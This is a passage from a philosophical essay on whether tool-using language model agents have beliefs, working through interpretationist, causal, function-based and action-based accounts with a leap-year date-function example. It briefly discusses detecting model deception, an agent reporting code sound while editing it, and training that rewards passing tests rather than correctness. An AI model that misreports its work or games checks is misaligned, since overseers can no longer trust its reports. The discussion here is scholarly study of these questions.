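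*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes this more exact with its "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights, sounds and smells. No single chemical explanation covers those behaviours and no others, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide it" covers them all. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so the mechanism already gives a single explanation of everything that attributing beliefs to the thermostat would cover.

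Tools help an agent to meet this condition. To find out whether the function accepts 29 February 2100, the agent might run it, read the source, search old bug reports or write to the programmer. These actions involve different calls and return different text, and the simplest description of them all is that the agent is trying to find out about the function. They also share a mechanism, since the network computes probabilities for the next token each time, but it does this in everything the agent does, including writing poems, so the mechanism doesn't distinguish checking the function from its other activities. Text-only models also vary their behaviour, as the 16 kinds of answer show, so they meet the condition to some extent.

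Christopher Peacocke described a more troubling case in 1983. A human body has no brain, and a computer on Mars controls it using an enormous list of what a typical person would do given each possible past and present stimulation. The body behaves just as a believer would, so pure interpretationism counts it as one, although the computer only looks up each move. Dennett gives a reason to think that nothing like this could exist. When designers make a system handle a little more, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude, so a list covering everything a person might meet would be impossibly large. Language models aren't such lists, since a fixed set of weights has to cope with inputs that nobody has written before. These points make the case a poor guide to real agents, but they don't show that behaviour is all there is to belief.

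Interpretationists also mean less by "belief" than readers may assume. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, on this view, very simple creatures may have beliefs, and belief doesn't require consciousness, sentience or intelligence. *AI Wellbeing* likewise finds that, on many such theories, systems that produce no language can have beliefs. People with a more demanding notion of belief often look inside the system. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein investigate both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act, and use interpretationism to assess the dispositions. Dennett puts behaviour first even when considering internal states, because he thinks they count as representations only through their role in regulating what the system does. Accounts that tie belief to having goals of one's own, discussed below, are harder for an agent to satisfy.

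### Davidson on what typed answers hide

Alan Turing proposed that a computer can think if a questioner who sees only its typed answers can't tell it from a person. Searle objected that we can learn too little from good answers about what goes on inside the computer, while Davidson objected that the questioner sees too little of the world around it. Davidson held that a computer must mean something by its answers in order to think, and that an interpreter can discover what it means only by seeing what in their shared world causes those answers. He also held that meaning requires a history of dealings with objects and with other people.

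This follows from his account of how we interpret anybody. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Her belief and desire make the action intelligible by fitting it into a larger pattern, which has to be broadly consistent. *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig 2011), a critical study of Davidson's arguments, illustrates a second constraint. Suppose Karla accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains. She does so because of what she believes and what the sentence means, and an interpreter starts out knowing neither. He can conclude that the sentence means that it is raining only if he assumes that she is mostly right about the weather.

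An interpreter who gets Karla's sentences through a slot in the wall and can't see the weather has nothing to match them to. Turing's questioner is in the same position. An interpreter who can read the date agent's session log and access the disk is much better placed, because they can trace the sentence "it accepts the date" to the output `True`, and `True` to a fault in the function. If they repair the function and ask again, the agent's sentence changes. A text-only model's sentences also have causes, in the training data, but the interpreter can't vary those causes and watch what happens.

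Davidson thought the interpreter must also see the agent as communicating with somebody about the function. He called this arrangement "triangulation" and gave two reasons for requiring it.

One reason concerns what a thought is about. A cow causes people to think "there's a cow", but so does everything between the cow and the thought, including light in the air and events in the eye, and so does whatever produced the cow. We need a reason to say the thought is about the cow rather than one of these other causes. Davidson brings in a second person who reacts to the same thing and also to the first person's reactions. If we trace the causes of both people's reactions outwards, the two lines meet at the cow.

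Davidson's other reason was that nobody can have a belief without understanding that a belief may be false. He compared a lone thinker to somebody bolted to one spot, who can see objects but can't work out how far away they are without a second position at a known distance from the first. Similarly, he thought, the idea that the world might differ from how I take it to be requires a second point of view, which only another speaker can provide.

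### An agent and a user working on one file

Suppose the user's booking program relies on the date function and has just accepted a booking for 29 February 2100. She tells the agent, which runs the function, gets `True` and repairs the leap-year test. She tries the booking again and reports that the program refused it.

This comes close to Davidson's triangle. One causal chain runs from the function through the booking program to the user's reaction, and another runs from the same function through the scaffold to the agent's reaction. What appeared on her screen affected her directly, and the token `True` affected only the agent, so neither is a good candidate for what the conversation is about. The user and the agent also react to each other. If she reported that the program still accepted the booking, the agent might look for a second copy of the function. A text-only model would react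 to her messages, and only through them to anything she was reacting to, so the two chains wouldn't meet at the function in this way.

The model lacks a person's history with words such as "date" and "accept". A person learned them from other people while using calendars and invitations, whereas the model learned most of its words from text before the session began. Training on tool use lets a model interact with programs, but the model gets only a reward and has nobody whose reaction to the program it could compare with its own. The session with the user supplies such a person, but it lasts an hour and leaves the weights unchanged.

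Davidson also requires each side to be aware that the other has thoughts about a world they share. The agent might tell the user that she is probably running an older copy. From outside, that looks like awareness that she is responding to something the agent hasn't seen, and an interpretationist has only this kind of evidence, even about people. So the lack of a history is the more serious gap.

### Whether believing takes two

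Ludwig argues that neither of Davidson's reasons shows that a second person is necessary. One thinker at two times is enough for the idea of error. For example, somebody sees a man on a distant hillside, walks closer for two minutes and finds only a small withered tree. She can't keep everything she thought, since men don't turn into trees, and the easiest way to make sense of it is that her earlier belief was false. The date agent's session has a similar structure. The agent reads the README and writes that the function is fine, then runs it and gets `True`. The contrast between what it wrote and the result comes from the run-time loop, with no other speaker involved, and a text-only model can't produce such a contrast for itself.

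Ludwig's second objection is that adding a person doesn't single out one cause. If two people watching the news cry out at the same moment, the picture on the screen is a common cause of their cries, but so are the signal, the broadcast from the studio and the event in the news. Likewise, the user and the agent are both reacting to the value the function returns, but also to the faulty line in its source and to the programmer's misunderstanding of leap years.

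When we interpret other people, Ludwig thinks, we settle such questions by using our own sense of which things are alike and which stand out. Davidson can't rely on this sense because it is a fact about our own minds, and he wanted to recover the facts about thought from public evidence alone. Using it also assumes that the other creature notices the same things, which is safe to assume about other people but not about thinkers in general. A model trained on human writing probably groups functions and dates much as we do, but we would need to check this, especially for a system that receives tokens rather than sights and sounds.

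If Ludwig is right, the user doesn't have to be part of the triangle. An interpreter still needs to see what the agent is responding to, and the tools make that visible whether or not anyone else is in the conversation.

### What a thinker without causal links would lose

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, agrees that passing Turing's test isn't enough for thought, but rejects Davidson's reason. He accepts Putnam's point that some thoughts depend on causal links. For example, if John sees Bob, and an exact duplicate of John sees an exact duplicate of Bob, John and his duplicate are in the same internal state. But John is thinking about Bob, and his duplicate is thinking about the other man, because a different man caused each thought.

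Kuczynski then imagines Robo-John, a copy of John that came together by chance in a sandstorm and gives all the same answers. Robo-John has no causal connection to Plato, so when it says "Plato was wise" it isn't referring to him. Davidson, as Kuczynski reads him, concludes that Robo-John doesn't think at all. Kuczynski replies that this would follow only if concepts were nothing but causal connections. Some concepts include such a connection as one component, and others don't need one. A brain that had always been in a vat couldn't think about Socrates or water. But it could understand what a leg is, since that depends on knowing what legs do, and it would be as good at mathematics as anyone else. It could also grasp claims that something has certain properties, such as that there is a four-legged creature chasing another, without being able to think about any particular cat or dog.

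He considers a critic who insists that even these thoughts require causal links. If so, he says, intelligence can't consist in seeing how propositions bear on one another, because a copy of Einstein's brain in a vat obviously wouldn't be stupid.

These examples all use brains, which we already take to be capable of thought, so they have the same weakness as the case of Izzy in his chamber. They give good reason to think that cutting the causal links wouldn't destroy a mind, but they don't show that a system without those links has a mind to begin with. Kuczynski leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks. He claims that if it doesn't, the missing links aren't the reason.

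If a text-only model can have beliefs at all, then on Kuczynski's view it could believe that any function which tests only for divisibility by 4 accepts 29 February 2100. That belief requires only arithmetic and a little programming, and no particular function has to have caused it. To believe this of the function on the user's disk, the model needs a causal link to that function, and the run supplies one. The pasted code may supply one too, since the user copied it from the file. We can't determine whether a link through copied text is good enough by predicting the model's answers.

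## Judging by what causes the agent's states and what they are for

On causal accounts of belief, a state is judged first by its links to the world and only later by behaviour, so these accounts give us a way to decide whether a link through copied text is good enough. Goldstein and Levinstein look for such states among a network's activations, the temporary patterns of numbers it produces while processing an input. For the date agent, the question is whether `True` puts the network into a state that is about the function on the user's disk.

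### States that carry information

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer's reading carries information about the temperature. Philosophers usually define this with probabilities. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, from 1981, a state $s$ carries the information that $p$ only if, given $s$ and certain background conditions, the probability of $p$ is 1. A looser definition asks only that the state make $p$ more probable:

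$$P(p \mid s) > P(p).$$

In the invented figures for the date function, `True` raised the chance of a fault from about 9.5% to 91%. That satisfies the looser definition of information, but it satisfies Dretske's only if the background conditions include the tool working properly. The README very slightly raised the probability that the function was sound, although the function was faulty. So information in the looser sense can support a false claim, which Dretske's definition rules out.

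Those figures concern the text in the transcript. To test whether the network's states carry information, researchers train a separate program, called a probe, to predict a fact from the activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the rules or the board. Probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%.

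A powerful probe could read the list of moves off the activations and compute the board itself, so its success alone would not show that the model represents the board. The researchers therefore edited the activations to change the state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which shows that the model was using the information. Later work suggests that the model also relies on many rules of thumb, so its representation of the board may be less orderly than the probe results imply.

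### Painted mules and stale files

Beliefs can be false, so an account of belief must allow for mistakes. The simplest causal account, on which a state is about whatever causes it, does not. Zebras cause people to think "zebra", but so do mules painted to look like zebras. If every cause counts, the thought means "zebra or painted mule", and somebody who has it while looking at a painted mule is right.

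The date agent raises the same difficulty. A faulty function can put the network into the state that follows `True`, but so can an old copy of the file or a dummy tool that always returns `True`. If the state is about all of these causes, the agent can't be mistaken when the tool is a dummy.

In 1977, Dennis Stampe answered that a state represents whatever it would be causally correlated with under optimal conditions, meaning those in which the mechanisms that produce the state work well. Jerry Fodor answered that some causes depend on others. Painted mules make people think "zebra" only because zebras do, but zebras would still make people think it if nobody had ever painted a mule. So the thought is about zebras, and someone who has it on seeing a painted mule is mistaken.

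Fodor's test gives the sensible result that the agent with the dummy tool has misrepresented the function. A dummy's `True` leads the network to treat the function as faulty only because `True` from a working tool is a sign that the function accepts the date, and the dependence doesn't run the other way. Stampe's account gives the same result if optimal conditions include a working scaffold, but someone has to specify those conditions without choosing them just to get the answer we want.

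### What a state was selected for

Function-based accounts get the standard from history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it. Hearts also make a noise, but the noise doesn't explain why there are still hearts. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say something has gone wrong with it.

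Karen Neander applied this idea to the toad. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with these states caught more flies. On her view, the states represent small, dark, moving objects because evolution selected them for responding to such objects. If one of them occurs when nothing is there, it has failed to perform its function, and the toad has misrepresented its surroundings. A tendency to make some errors can even be useful, because an animal does better with many false alarms than with one missed predator.

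Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a network functions much as natural selection gives functions to traits. Training adjusts the weights to reduce error, so arrangements that reduce error tend to persist. Mutations are random, while training moves the weights in a direction calculated to help, but they think this difference is irrelevant because both processes favour some results over others and so supply a standard for success and failure.

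Some philosophers think AI systems get their functions from the intentions of designers and users rather than from selection, just as a corkscrew has its function because somebody made it to open bottles. This view changes what a tool can add to a model after its training ends.

### Causal chains that run through text

No cat has caused an activation in a text-only model the way a cat in the room affects a person's eyes. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. The first is that causal chains can be long. Cats caused people to write about cats, and that writing shaped the model. The second is that a causal account has to allow more than one kind of causal relation anyway. In Stampe's example, a barometer represents an approaching storm although neither the storm nor the reading causes the other. A drop in air pressure causes both.

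The copy of a function that a user pastes into a conversation is like the barometer. The line `return year % 4 == 0` on her disk caused the copy that the model reads, and it will also cause the function to return `True` for 29 February 2100 when somebody runs it. A text-only model that reads the copy can therefore be in a state that carries information about that particular function on her disk and about a run that hasn't happened yet. By this standard, copied text is good enough unless she edits the file after copying it, which a text-only model would have no way to notice.

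Goldstein and Levinstein add that a capable model could form hypotheses about whatever produced its text, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite Shai and colleagues, who in 2024 trained networks on sequences generated by processes with hidden states. The networks saw only the sequences, but their activations came to represent how probable each hidden state was. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that direct evidence of models forming explicit hypotheses about the world is limited.

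These replies rely on causal links, which connect a model's activations to too many things. Activations about cats are linked to cats, but they are also linked, by equally real causal chains, to the keyboards on which people typed sentences about cats. A theory has to explain why the activations are about the cats rather than the keyboards. On a function-based account, selection explains this.

### The vector grounding problem

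Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system that handles them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same about language models, which compute with vectors, or lists of numbers. They distinguish five things that people call grounding:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it represents.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a concept to perceptions and movements.
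- Relational grounding connects words to other words.
- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do to make sure they have understood each other.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of facts, such as a database.

They think only referential grounding solves the problem. Harnad's solution was sensorimotor, and they object that it ties one representation inside the system to another without explaining how the sensory representation comes to be about a horse.

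The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding. A system's internal states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying that information.

The relations can be indirect, as they are for people who think about enriched uranium without having been near any. Text reflects the world in its structure as well as its statements. For example, people tend to narrate events in the order they happened, as Caesar did with "veni, vidi, vici". Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a language model is one more link in the chain by which people pass on information. But they accept, in a later blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, that a model differs substantially from animals in depending completely on such chains.

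Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that how a state got its meaning is a separate question from whether it has any, so the meaning need not belong only to the people at the start of the chain. Someone who learned about uranium from a teacher depends on the teacher for the thought, but once she has it, it is about uranium whether or not anyone interprets her.

#### Selection by raters and by prediction

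The condition about selection is harder to meet, since a model that predicts text seems to be selected only for doing that. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns the later stage of training, when developers adjust a model to fit human preferences. In a simplified case, judges choose the more truthful of two answers to the same question, and training makes answers like it more probable. Training preserves internal states that carry information about the world because they help produce such answers. The success of these states then depends on how the world is, and not only on which words usually follow which.

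Grindrod (2024) found it odd that a relatively minor adjustment should determine whether a system's states are about things, since the earlier training produces most of what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive performance and meaning are separate matters, because very simple organisms have meaningful states. Their answer is consistent, but it has the awkward consequence that two models could give nearly the same answers about Paris while only one of them had states about Paris.

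Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone can be enough. There are vastly more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network that keeps track of the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises wordings. Othello-GPT is the best example. Its training did not reward it for representing the board, but keeping track of the board helped it predict moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to restricted domains, since Othello has fixed pieces and exact rules, which ordinary text lacks.

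The argument from preferences relies on the judges. If they share the programmer's misconception about leap years, training will favour answers that repeat it, and it is then unclear whether training has selected states for tracking the calendar or for tracking what judges believe about it. Cojocariu argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. The reliance on judges may be part of the reason. A defender can reply that judges' preferences are worth using because judges are mostly right about factual questions, but then the model's link to the facts is only as good as the judges' own.

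#### Reference without a hook

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a representation as hooking onto something in the world. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects that the metaphor suggests a fixed line from one word to one thing. We judge that other people are talking about Paris by whether they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answer questions about it, accept corrections and return to the topic later, not by finding such a line in their heads. Rhee calls this whole pattern a "referential profile" and argues that context determines which parts are active. A model has no perceptions or memories of Paris, but it has numerical relations that training derived from the way people write about Paris, and Rhee thinks these may support a limited, second-hand kind of reference.

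The case for profiles is mostly philosophical, and Rhee describes the supporting findings from inside models as indirect evidence. But the idea fits the date agent rather well. An unexpected `False` can lead the agent to distinguish the file on the disk from the pasted text, so a tool result can correct what the agent is referring to as well as what it claims.

None of these accounts claims that having content makes a state a belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave open whether models understand or know anything, and point out that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing about them. So showing that a state is about the function isn't enough to show that the agent believes something about it.

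### What one session adds

The weights don't change during a session, so training selects nothing new. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this point strictly to SayCan, the household robot that Shanahan also discussed. Its developers didn't train the language model further on whether the robot's actions succeeded, so they conclude that the robot's body added nothing to what the model's states were about. The same reasoning applies to a model connected to a Python interpreter after training. Each run creates a new causal link between the network and a particular function, but it doesn't change what any of the network's states are for.

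This is less damaging to the case for tools than it sounds. Evolution selected a toad's perceptual states for responding to a kind of thing, and the fly now in front of it is a new instance of that kind. Similarly, if training has already given a network states whose function is to track what a tool reports, tracking the output `True` for 29 February 2100 can be a new exercise of that function. A model that had never met a tool in training would have to rely on states that training selected for something broader, such as tracking what a text says is so. Those might well be enough for `True`, since it is an English word.

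Even the claim that nothing is selected during a session may be too strong. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in their input, which is called in-context learning. Some researchers think the network carries out something like a small optimisation as it processes the examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that, if so, this processing could itself select activation patterns for fitting the world, provided the examples concern the world. The agent that repairs a function, runs it and repairs it again has a series of such examples in its transcript. The suggestion depends on a theory of in-context learning that is still under discussion, so it is a reason for caution but does not yet show that sessions create new functions.

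In-context learning also answers an objection about frozen weights. The philosopher Grace Helton argued in 2018 that you have a belief only if you ought to revise it in response to strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do something only if you can. A system with fixed weights might seem unable to revise anything, and therefore unable to have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply by distinguishing dispositional beliefs, which a person has even while asleep, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. In a language model, the weights would store the dispositional beliefs and the activations would contain the occurrent ones. The activations change when evidence arrives, so Helton's argument doesn't rule out occurrent beliefs. For the date agent, the conclusion that the function is faulty could meet Helton's condition during the session, but whatever the weights store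 about leap years could not.

If functions come from what designers and users intend, a session can give a model's states new functions without any training. A user does this when she connects the model to an interpreter so that it can check her code. This makes functions easy to get, perhaps too easy, since she could also give a broken thermometer the function of reporting the temperature, even though it would be useless for that. Whether the model's states have the contact with the world that belief requires would still depend mostly on what causes them.

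It is also unclear which thing has the content. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it is the base model, the temporary state of the whole scaffold, a planning module or a loop that runs over time, and suggest that different components may get their content in different ways. The line about the century rule in the date agent's notes file, for example, was not selected for carrying information, but it already has a meaning because it is an English sentence.

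### What training on results selects for

Developers have connected tools to training in very different ways, and the differences matter a great deal on a function-based account. Toolformer, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2023, started from ordinary text. A language model proposed places where a tool call might help, the researchers ran the calls, and they kept a call only if its result made the next few words of the original text easier to predict. Write $L$ for the model's prediction error on those words. The rule was to keep the call if

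$$\min(L_{\text{no call}},\ L_{\text{call without result}}) - L_{\text{call with result}} \geq \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. They then trained the model on the text with the surviving calls inserted.

Suppose a web page says, wrongly, that 2100 will be a leap year. The right answer from a calendar tool would make the page harder to predict, so the rule would discard the call, but it would keep a call to a broken tool whose answer matched the page. Most of what people write about calendars is true, so over a large collection of text the rule would still favour tools that work. But it would favour them because their answers match what people wrote, which is the same second-hand link to the world that a text-only model has.

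The training loop that Lambert describes, in which a grader rewards a whole attempt, can cut out that step. DeepSeek trained its R1 model in 2025 partly by running the code it wrote against test cases and rewarding solutions that passed. The reward depended on what happened when the program ran, so nobody had to write a passing solution first. In agent training, the results of earlier runs also enter the transcript, so the model can be rewarded for using them.

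A toy version shows what such training selects. Suppose an agent has to report whether a date function is faulty, half of the functions it sees are faulty, and it earns 1 for a correct report and 0 otherwise. It can go by the README or by the result of a run. Let $q$ be the probability that it goes by the run, and suppose that training adjusts a single number $\lambda$, with $q = 1/(1 + e^{-\lambda})$. If the average rewards are $R_{\text{run}}$ and $R_{\text{README}}$, the expected reward is $qR_{\text{run}} + (1-q)R_{\text{README}}$, and it rises with $\lambda$ at the rate

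$$q(1-q)\,(R_{\text{run}} - R_{\text{README}}).$$

On the earlier figures, the run gives the right answer 99% of the time. In 90% of faulty cases and 95% of sound ones, the README states that the program handles leap years, so an agent that believes the README is right only 52.5% of the time. If the agent starts with $q = 0.5$, the rate is $0.25 \times 0.465$, or about 0.116, and training pushes it towards using the run. If a dummy that always returns `True` replaces the tool, going by the run is right half the time, the rate is about $-0.006$, and training pushes the agent very slightly towards the README.

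Training selects states because they track a tool's results only where tracking them increases reward, which requires the results to vary with the facts that determine the reward. This is close to what the function-based account requires. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a parallel point about robots. When developers train a single network on images, instructions and movements that achieve goals, as with Google's RT-2, some internal states persist because they help the robot succeed, and that plausibly gives them new functions that a language model on its own didn't have. They don't discuss training on code in this way, but the same reasoning seems to apply, because a program crashing is as definite a failure as a gripper missing a cup.

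The toad's states helped it catch flies, but Neander says they represent small, dark, moving objects. A similar problem arises for a coding agent, whose states helped it pass tests. If the tests cover only dates from 1901 to 2099, the faulty leap-year function passes all of them, and training rewards the agent even if it leaves the bug in place. A state we would like to describe as "this function is correct" may then be better described as "this function will pass". Functions that pass are usually correct, just as small, dark, moving things in a pond are usually flies, and the reward doesn't distinguish passing from being correct. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly "alien" and don't match human concepts. Better tests would bring those contents closer to human concepts.

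Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, raised a more basic worry. Engineers also tune an ordinary controller, such as one that keeps a tank at a set temperature, until its internal states guide it successfully. People judge the success in both cases, so why should the network's states have content if the controller's don't? The most consistent answer is that the controller's states do have some. Similarly, Goldstein and Levinstein think robot vacuum cleaners meet some of the conditions on representation to a lesser degree than language models. If the controller's states have content, training on tool results can give an agent's states content without making the agent different in kind from the controller. Telling them apart requires looking at how much their states represent and how each system uses those states.

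What tools change also depends on how much contact with the world one thinks text can provide. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that preference training is enough, a text-only chatbot already had states about the world, and tools add links to particular things and some new functions. If the raters' link to the facts can't be passed on, training on results supplies the first selection that doesn't go through a person's opinion. Tools determine whether a model has states about the world only on the second view, and only if its developers trained it on results.

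### The same tokens from an imitation

On a causal account, what an agent's state is about can depend on something that makes no difference to its input. For example, Kuczynski's John and his duplicate are in the same internal state but think about different men.

A scripted tool that returns prepared strings is an imitation, and so is a second language model that writes whatever a tool would probably have returned. Developers can use such a model to build a practice environment without connecting it to any real system. Running code on a separate copy of the user's files isn't an imitation in the sense that matters for the date function, because a real processor runs the real code and the result would change if the code did.

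Suppose the date agent asks the programmer whether any customers have booked 29 February 2100 and is told that two have. In one session, the programmer checked the bookings and replied. In another, a developer's test, a script supplied the same words and there were no customers. The weights and transcripts are identical, so the activations are practically identical too. On the simplest causal account, the agent's state in the test is about the script, because the script caused it, so the agent hasn't made a mistake. On Fodor's account, the agent has a false belief about customers, since scripted replies influence it in this way only because genuine ones do.

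On a function-based account, the answer also depends on the agent's training. If training selected its states for tracking what real correspondents report, the test has fooled it. If every correspondent in training was a script, the function of those states may be only to track what the reply says, and then the agent doesn't obviously represent customers in either session. The agent would need some contact with people who had customers, or a link to customers through the long chain of human writing, for the word "customers" to have its usual meaning.

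Coelho Mollo and Millière take the dependence on history further with Swamp LLM, a network much like Robo-John, which by chance starts with exactly the weights of a trained network. They say that its states wouldn't be about anything, because it has no causal history and nothing selected those states to do a job. Even a brief period of further training would begin to give them functions.

An interpretationist will find this hard to accept, because if two agents do exactly the same things in every situation, a difference in their beliefs explains nothing either does. A defender of causal accounts can reply that beliefs are also supposed to be true or false. The two sessions with the programmer's reply produce the same report, but someone who relies on it to cancel bookings will be right to do so in one case and have nothing to cancel in the other. To say which report is true, we need to know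 what each is about, and we can't learn that from the agent's behaviour in the session.

The agent can sometimes find out for itself whether a system is an imitation, for instance by asking the script a question that nobody prepared an answer to. Whether it tends to do so depends on its training. If every training environment is an imitation, the agent never gets more reward by telling imitations from real systems. The difference in reward in the toy formula is then zero, and training doesn't select any state for making the distinction. Such an agent might still write "this is only a test environment", since people have written sentences like that, but it would have had no practice at judging whether that is true.

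## Judging by whether the agent acts for a goal

If an agent writes "this is only a test environment" and then acts as if real customers were waiting, its words and its behaviour point to different beliefs. Philosophers who hold action-based accounts judge by the behaviour. In 1927 Frank Ramsey suggested that we could say a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar is poisonous, and mean only that it avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous and wastes a meal if they aren't, and for Ramsey that is why the chicken's belief is about poison.

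But avoiding poison is useful only to a chicken that would rather not be ill, so the account needs goals as well as acts. Stalnaker's definition of belief already includes them. He defines belief as a disposition to act in ways that would serve your desires if the belief were true, and desire as a disposition to act in ways that would bring about what you want if your beliefs were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a definition of desire has to mention belief because, if wanting were only a tendency to behave in a certain way, a woman who tends to stutter would want to stutter. Someone who wants a yellow mango will go to the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on what she believes will get her one.

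Because each definition relies on the other, a single act can't tell us what somebody believes or what they want. Suppose the date agent adds the century rule to the leap-year test. Let $p$ be its degree of belief that the function is faulty, $V$ what it gains by changing a faulty function, and $C$ what it loses by changing a sound one. The edit is worth making when

$$pV > (1-p)C.$$

If $V$ and $C$ are equal, the edit shows that $p$ is above 50%, but if $V$ is nine times $C$, it shows only that $p$ is above 10%. For a saboteur who wants functions to be wrong, $V$ and $C$ are both negative, and if they are equal, the same edit shows that $p$ is *below* 50%. Smolin and Wilder could infer degrees of belief from decisions because their prompts stated the payoffs.

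We can usually guess an animal's goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, whereas researchers still dispute what drives a language model has, if any. They consider "reduce training loss" an obvious but poor candidate, like saying that every animal aims to spread its genes, which may be true in a sense but isn't something animals think about.

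### Why a chat log is weak evidence

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to know when a model is deceiving somebody, which they can't establish without knowing what it believes. The best evidence of deception is someone acting against what they assert, like a builder who calls the wiring safe but won't touch it. In a conversation, though, nearly everything a model does is produce more text. It is easy to get a model to contradict itself, but that leaves two sentences and no obvious way to tell which one it believes.

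Tools let researchers compare what a model says with what it does. If the date agent reports that the function handles leap years correctly and then, without being asked, adds the century rule, the edit is a reason to doubt the report. For this reason, Smith and colleagues suggest that coding agents may be better subjects than chatbots. Even without tools, researchers can test whether models will work for what they say they want. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes experiments in which models improved their output when urged to try harder, but not when better output would help achieve outcomes they had said they preferred.

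But a tool call is still text, and it becomes an act only because the scaffold carries it out. An agent might generate calls with as little regard for their effects as a parrot has for the effects of saying "fire!". A single mismatch between what an agent reports and what it edits can't rule this out. The mismatch may also have an innocent explanation, since Smith and colleagues found that changing the prompt sometimes seems to change what a model believes, or may start it playing a role.

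They suggest a better method with the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. Perhaps it means to mislead its owner, or perhaps it has only learned that whining opens the door. To find out, they would watch what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. The whining fits both explanations, so the experimenter has to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes.

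### Two standards from the animal laboratory

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed criteria for when an animal's act justifies attributing beliefs and desires to it. The act is evidence of belief if the animal does it because it has learned that the act leads to a certain outcome. It is evidence of desire if it changes when that outcome loses its value.

A chick that runs towards food looks as if it wants the food and believes that running will get it there. Wayne Hershberger tested this in 1986 with a runway in which the food cup moved in the same direction as the chick at twice its speed, so the chick could reach the food only by walking away from it. The chicks went on chasing the cup. If their running had depended on what they had learned about running and food, it should have changed when the link was reversed. Since it didn't, a reflex explains their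 running as well as a belief would.

Rats that press a lever for sugar pellets show better evidence of acting for a goal. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Dickinson made some rats ill after they had eaten the pellets, then let them press the lever again with no pellets coming out. They pressed less than rats that had been made ill at other times. If pellets had come out, the rats might simply have learned to stop pressing because they disliked them. Without pellets, they had to combine what they already knew about the lever with the pellets' new value.

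Adams also found that rats with much more practice at the lever kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted. Their pressing had become a habit. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* makes the same distinction for AI systems. Under goal-directed control, a system represents how valuable an outcome is and which acts lead to it, and uses both to work out what to do. Under habitual control, it has learned which acts tend to be rewarded in which situations but doesn't represent what the reward is.

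### When the check passes whatever the agent edits

To apply the belief standard to the date agent, a tester has to cut the link between its edits and their outcome. Suppose she gives the agent twenty faulty functions for practice and tells it to repair ten and hand in ten untouched. After each one, the scaffold reports whether the date check passed. She runs 200 sessions in each of three groups:

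- In the linked group, the check passes only the repaired functions.
- In the rigged group, the check passes whatever the agent edits, and also when it edits nothing.
- In the control group, the check passes half of the repaired functions and half of the untouched ones.

Every agent then gets the function that accepts 29 February 2100. The tester explains that she only needs the same check to pass, that she will delete the file afterwards, and that each edit costs a little. This time no result comes back, so any difference between the groups must come from the practice. The strength of the link is the difference

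$$\Delta P = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{edit}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no edit}).$$

Invented counts show what success would look like:

| Group | Passes after an edit | Passes after no edit | $\Delta P$ | Sessions in which the agent edits the last function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 184 of 200 |
| Rigged | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 46 of 200 |
| Control | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 52 of 200 |

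The rigged group sees twice as many passes as the linked group, so it might edit less because things had been going well. To rule this out, the control group sees as many passes as the linked group, but editing has no effect on them. The control group's rate of editing is still 66 percentage points lower than the linked group's, with a standard error of under 4 points, so the lost link between editing and passing must be responsible.

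The agent would fail the test if it edited at nearly the same rate in every group, for example in 184, 181 and 183 sessions. Before comparing it to the chicks, the tester should consider whether the agent wants something other than to pass the check. An agent that edits the file and reports that the check is worthless has learned about the link and may care whether the function is right. An agent in the rigged group that edits the file and reports that the edit will make the check pass has failed the test.

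A text-only model would have the link only while a person entered its edits into the computer and typed the results back to the model. Tools therefore matter more on an action-based account than on Dennett's, because they give the model's outputs regular effects on things other than the reader, and without effects its acts would have nothing to depend on.

### When the outcome stops mattering

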